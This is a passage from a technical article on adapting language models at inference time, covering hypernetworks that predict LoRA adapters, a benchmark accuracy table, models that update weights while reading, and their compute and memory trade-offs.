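where ε is random noise, drawn separately for each number. In another version, the hypernetwork predicts how to mix 50 adapters trained earlier, and the noise varies the proportions. During training, it tries several random adapters for each question and learns only from the one that predicts the answer best. Training on all of them would encourage it to shrink the spread until every sample was the same.

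The table compares these versions with hypernetworks that predict a single adapter. The versions that predict a range of adapters use the average of that range here, so each model answers once.

| Average accuracy on seven benchmarks, % | Direct, single | Direct, range | Mixture, single | Mixture, range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 17.7 | 21.1 | 19.5 | 31.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 23.3 | 27.1 | 36.3 | 38.9 |
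| Qwen3 1.7B | 41.3 | 48.4 | 50.1 | 55.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 47.4 | 50.5 | 56.6 | 56.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 61.4 | 61.5 | 67.1 | 65.3 |

Khan and colleagues report gains of 4.6% to 11.7% on nine benchmarks, but their main results cover seven. The differences in the table run from a loss of 1.8 points to a gain of 11.8. Both versions gain about 3.5 points on average, mostly from the smaller models. Predicting a range made almost no difference to Qwen3 4B's score or lowered it slightly.

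The range also allows voting over answers from several randomly drawn adapters, instead of over several answers sampled from one adapted model. In the detailed results for three models, with 32 answers per question, each method did better in three of the six comparisons.

Khan and colleagues compare their method with full fine-tuning, LoRA, a system that chooses among trained adapters, and the single-update hypernetworks, but not with demonstrations in the prompt or with TTT. They argue that it takes less computation than TTT because it needs no gradient steps at inference, but they give no timings. The language model has to process the query twice, first to supply the hypernetwork's input and then with the adapter.

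Much of the benefit may not depend on the individual query. The researchers averaged the updates for half the questions in each benchmark, and the averaged update still worked well on the other half. They also found that a single ordinary LoRA adapter was competitive on unfamiliar subjects when training had covered only a few subjects, and that the hypernetwork's advantage grew as they added more subjects.

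This approach cannot replace demonstrations of a new rule, because the query does not contain the rule. Given only [6, 1, 8, 2], the hypernetwork cannot determine whether the user wants the remaining numbers reversed or sorted. Two companies could send it the same customer message and need different answers, but it would predict the same adapter for both.

### Updating the weights while reading

A model can instead update some of its own weights as it reads a text. End-to-End TTT, a model by Tandon and colleagues, does this by continuing to learn next-token prediction as it reads. In-Place TTT, from April 2026, also updates some of its weights during reading. The model uses the updated weights to process later text, so it does not need a cache that grows with every token.

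Some of the compute is again used earlier, in the model's special pre-training, and the rest is moderate. For 10,000 tokens of demonstrations in a model the size of Llama 3.1 8B, one forward and one backward pass through all the weights takes about 5 × 10¹⁴ operations, roughly 400 times fewer than the five-million-token TTT run in the cost comparison. Training only some of the layers takes even fewer operations.

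The altered weights can take up more memory than a few demonstrations. One complete feed-forward network in Llama 3.1 8B has about 176 million weights, or 352 MB, as much as the cache of 2,700 tokens. Changing even one such network for each task therefore saves memory only when the text is longer than 2,700 tokens.

A fixed-size memory also has to lose some details of a long text. Reviewing earlier work in 2025, Eyuboglu and colleagues noted that models that learn while reading did not match attention on tasks that depend on exact recall. That judgement predates both newer models, but it suggests which tests matter most, such as whether the model can still recall a particular name or number after 100,000 tokens.

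Predicting the next token is not an ideal way to learn from demonstrations. The model practises the rule when it predicts [5, 2] after seeing the first solved list and the input [7, 2, 5]. But it also trains on predicting that input, which is arbitrary and teaches it nothing about the rule. Akyürek and colleagues avoided this by training the model only on outputs. They also trained it on the demonstrations in several orders, whereas a model that reads its examples once sees only one order.

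Hypernetworks can also process a long text in pieces. Liu and colleagues built a version of SHINE that uses the update from each piece to help it read the next, then joins the resulting adapters at the end. They trained it on texts of up to 18,000 tokens. On meeting summaries, it scored 19.9, compared with 22.4 when the model had the text in its prompt and 4.8 when it had no text. On HotpotQA, where questions require combining specific facts, it scored 32.7, compared with 55.9 with the text and 27.0 without it. The adapters seem to keep the gist of a long text much better than its details.

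Zhong and colleagues tried to have CLIK update its previous adapter after every turn of a conversation, so that it would not have to read the original document again. On SQuAD, the F1 score fell to 25.2, far below the 46.3 it reached by simply keeping the first adapter. They had not trained CLIK to take an adapter as its input, and an adapter is hard to read. For any invertible matrix R,

BA = (BR)(R⁻¹A)

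so the same weight update can appear as endlessly many different pairs of matrices. The researchers suggest training a hypernetwork on such updates directly, or fixing some of the matrices for all documents, as CLIK-B does, so that adapters from different turns become comparable.
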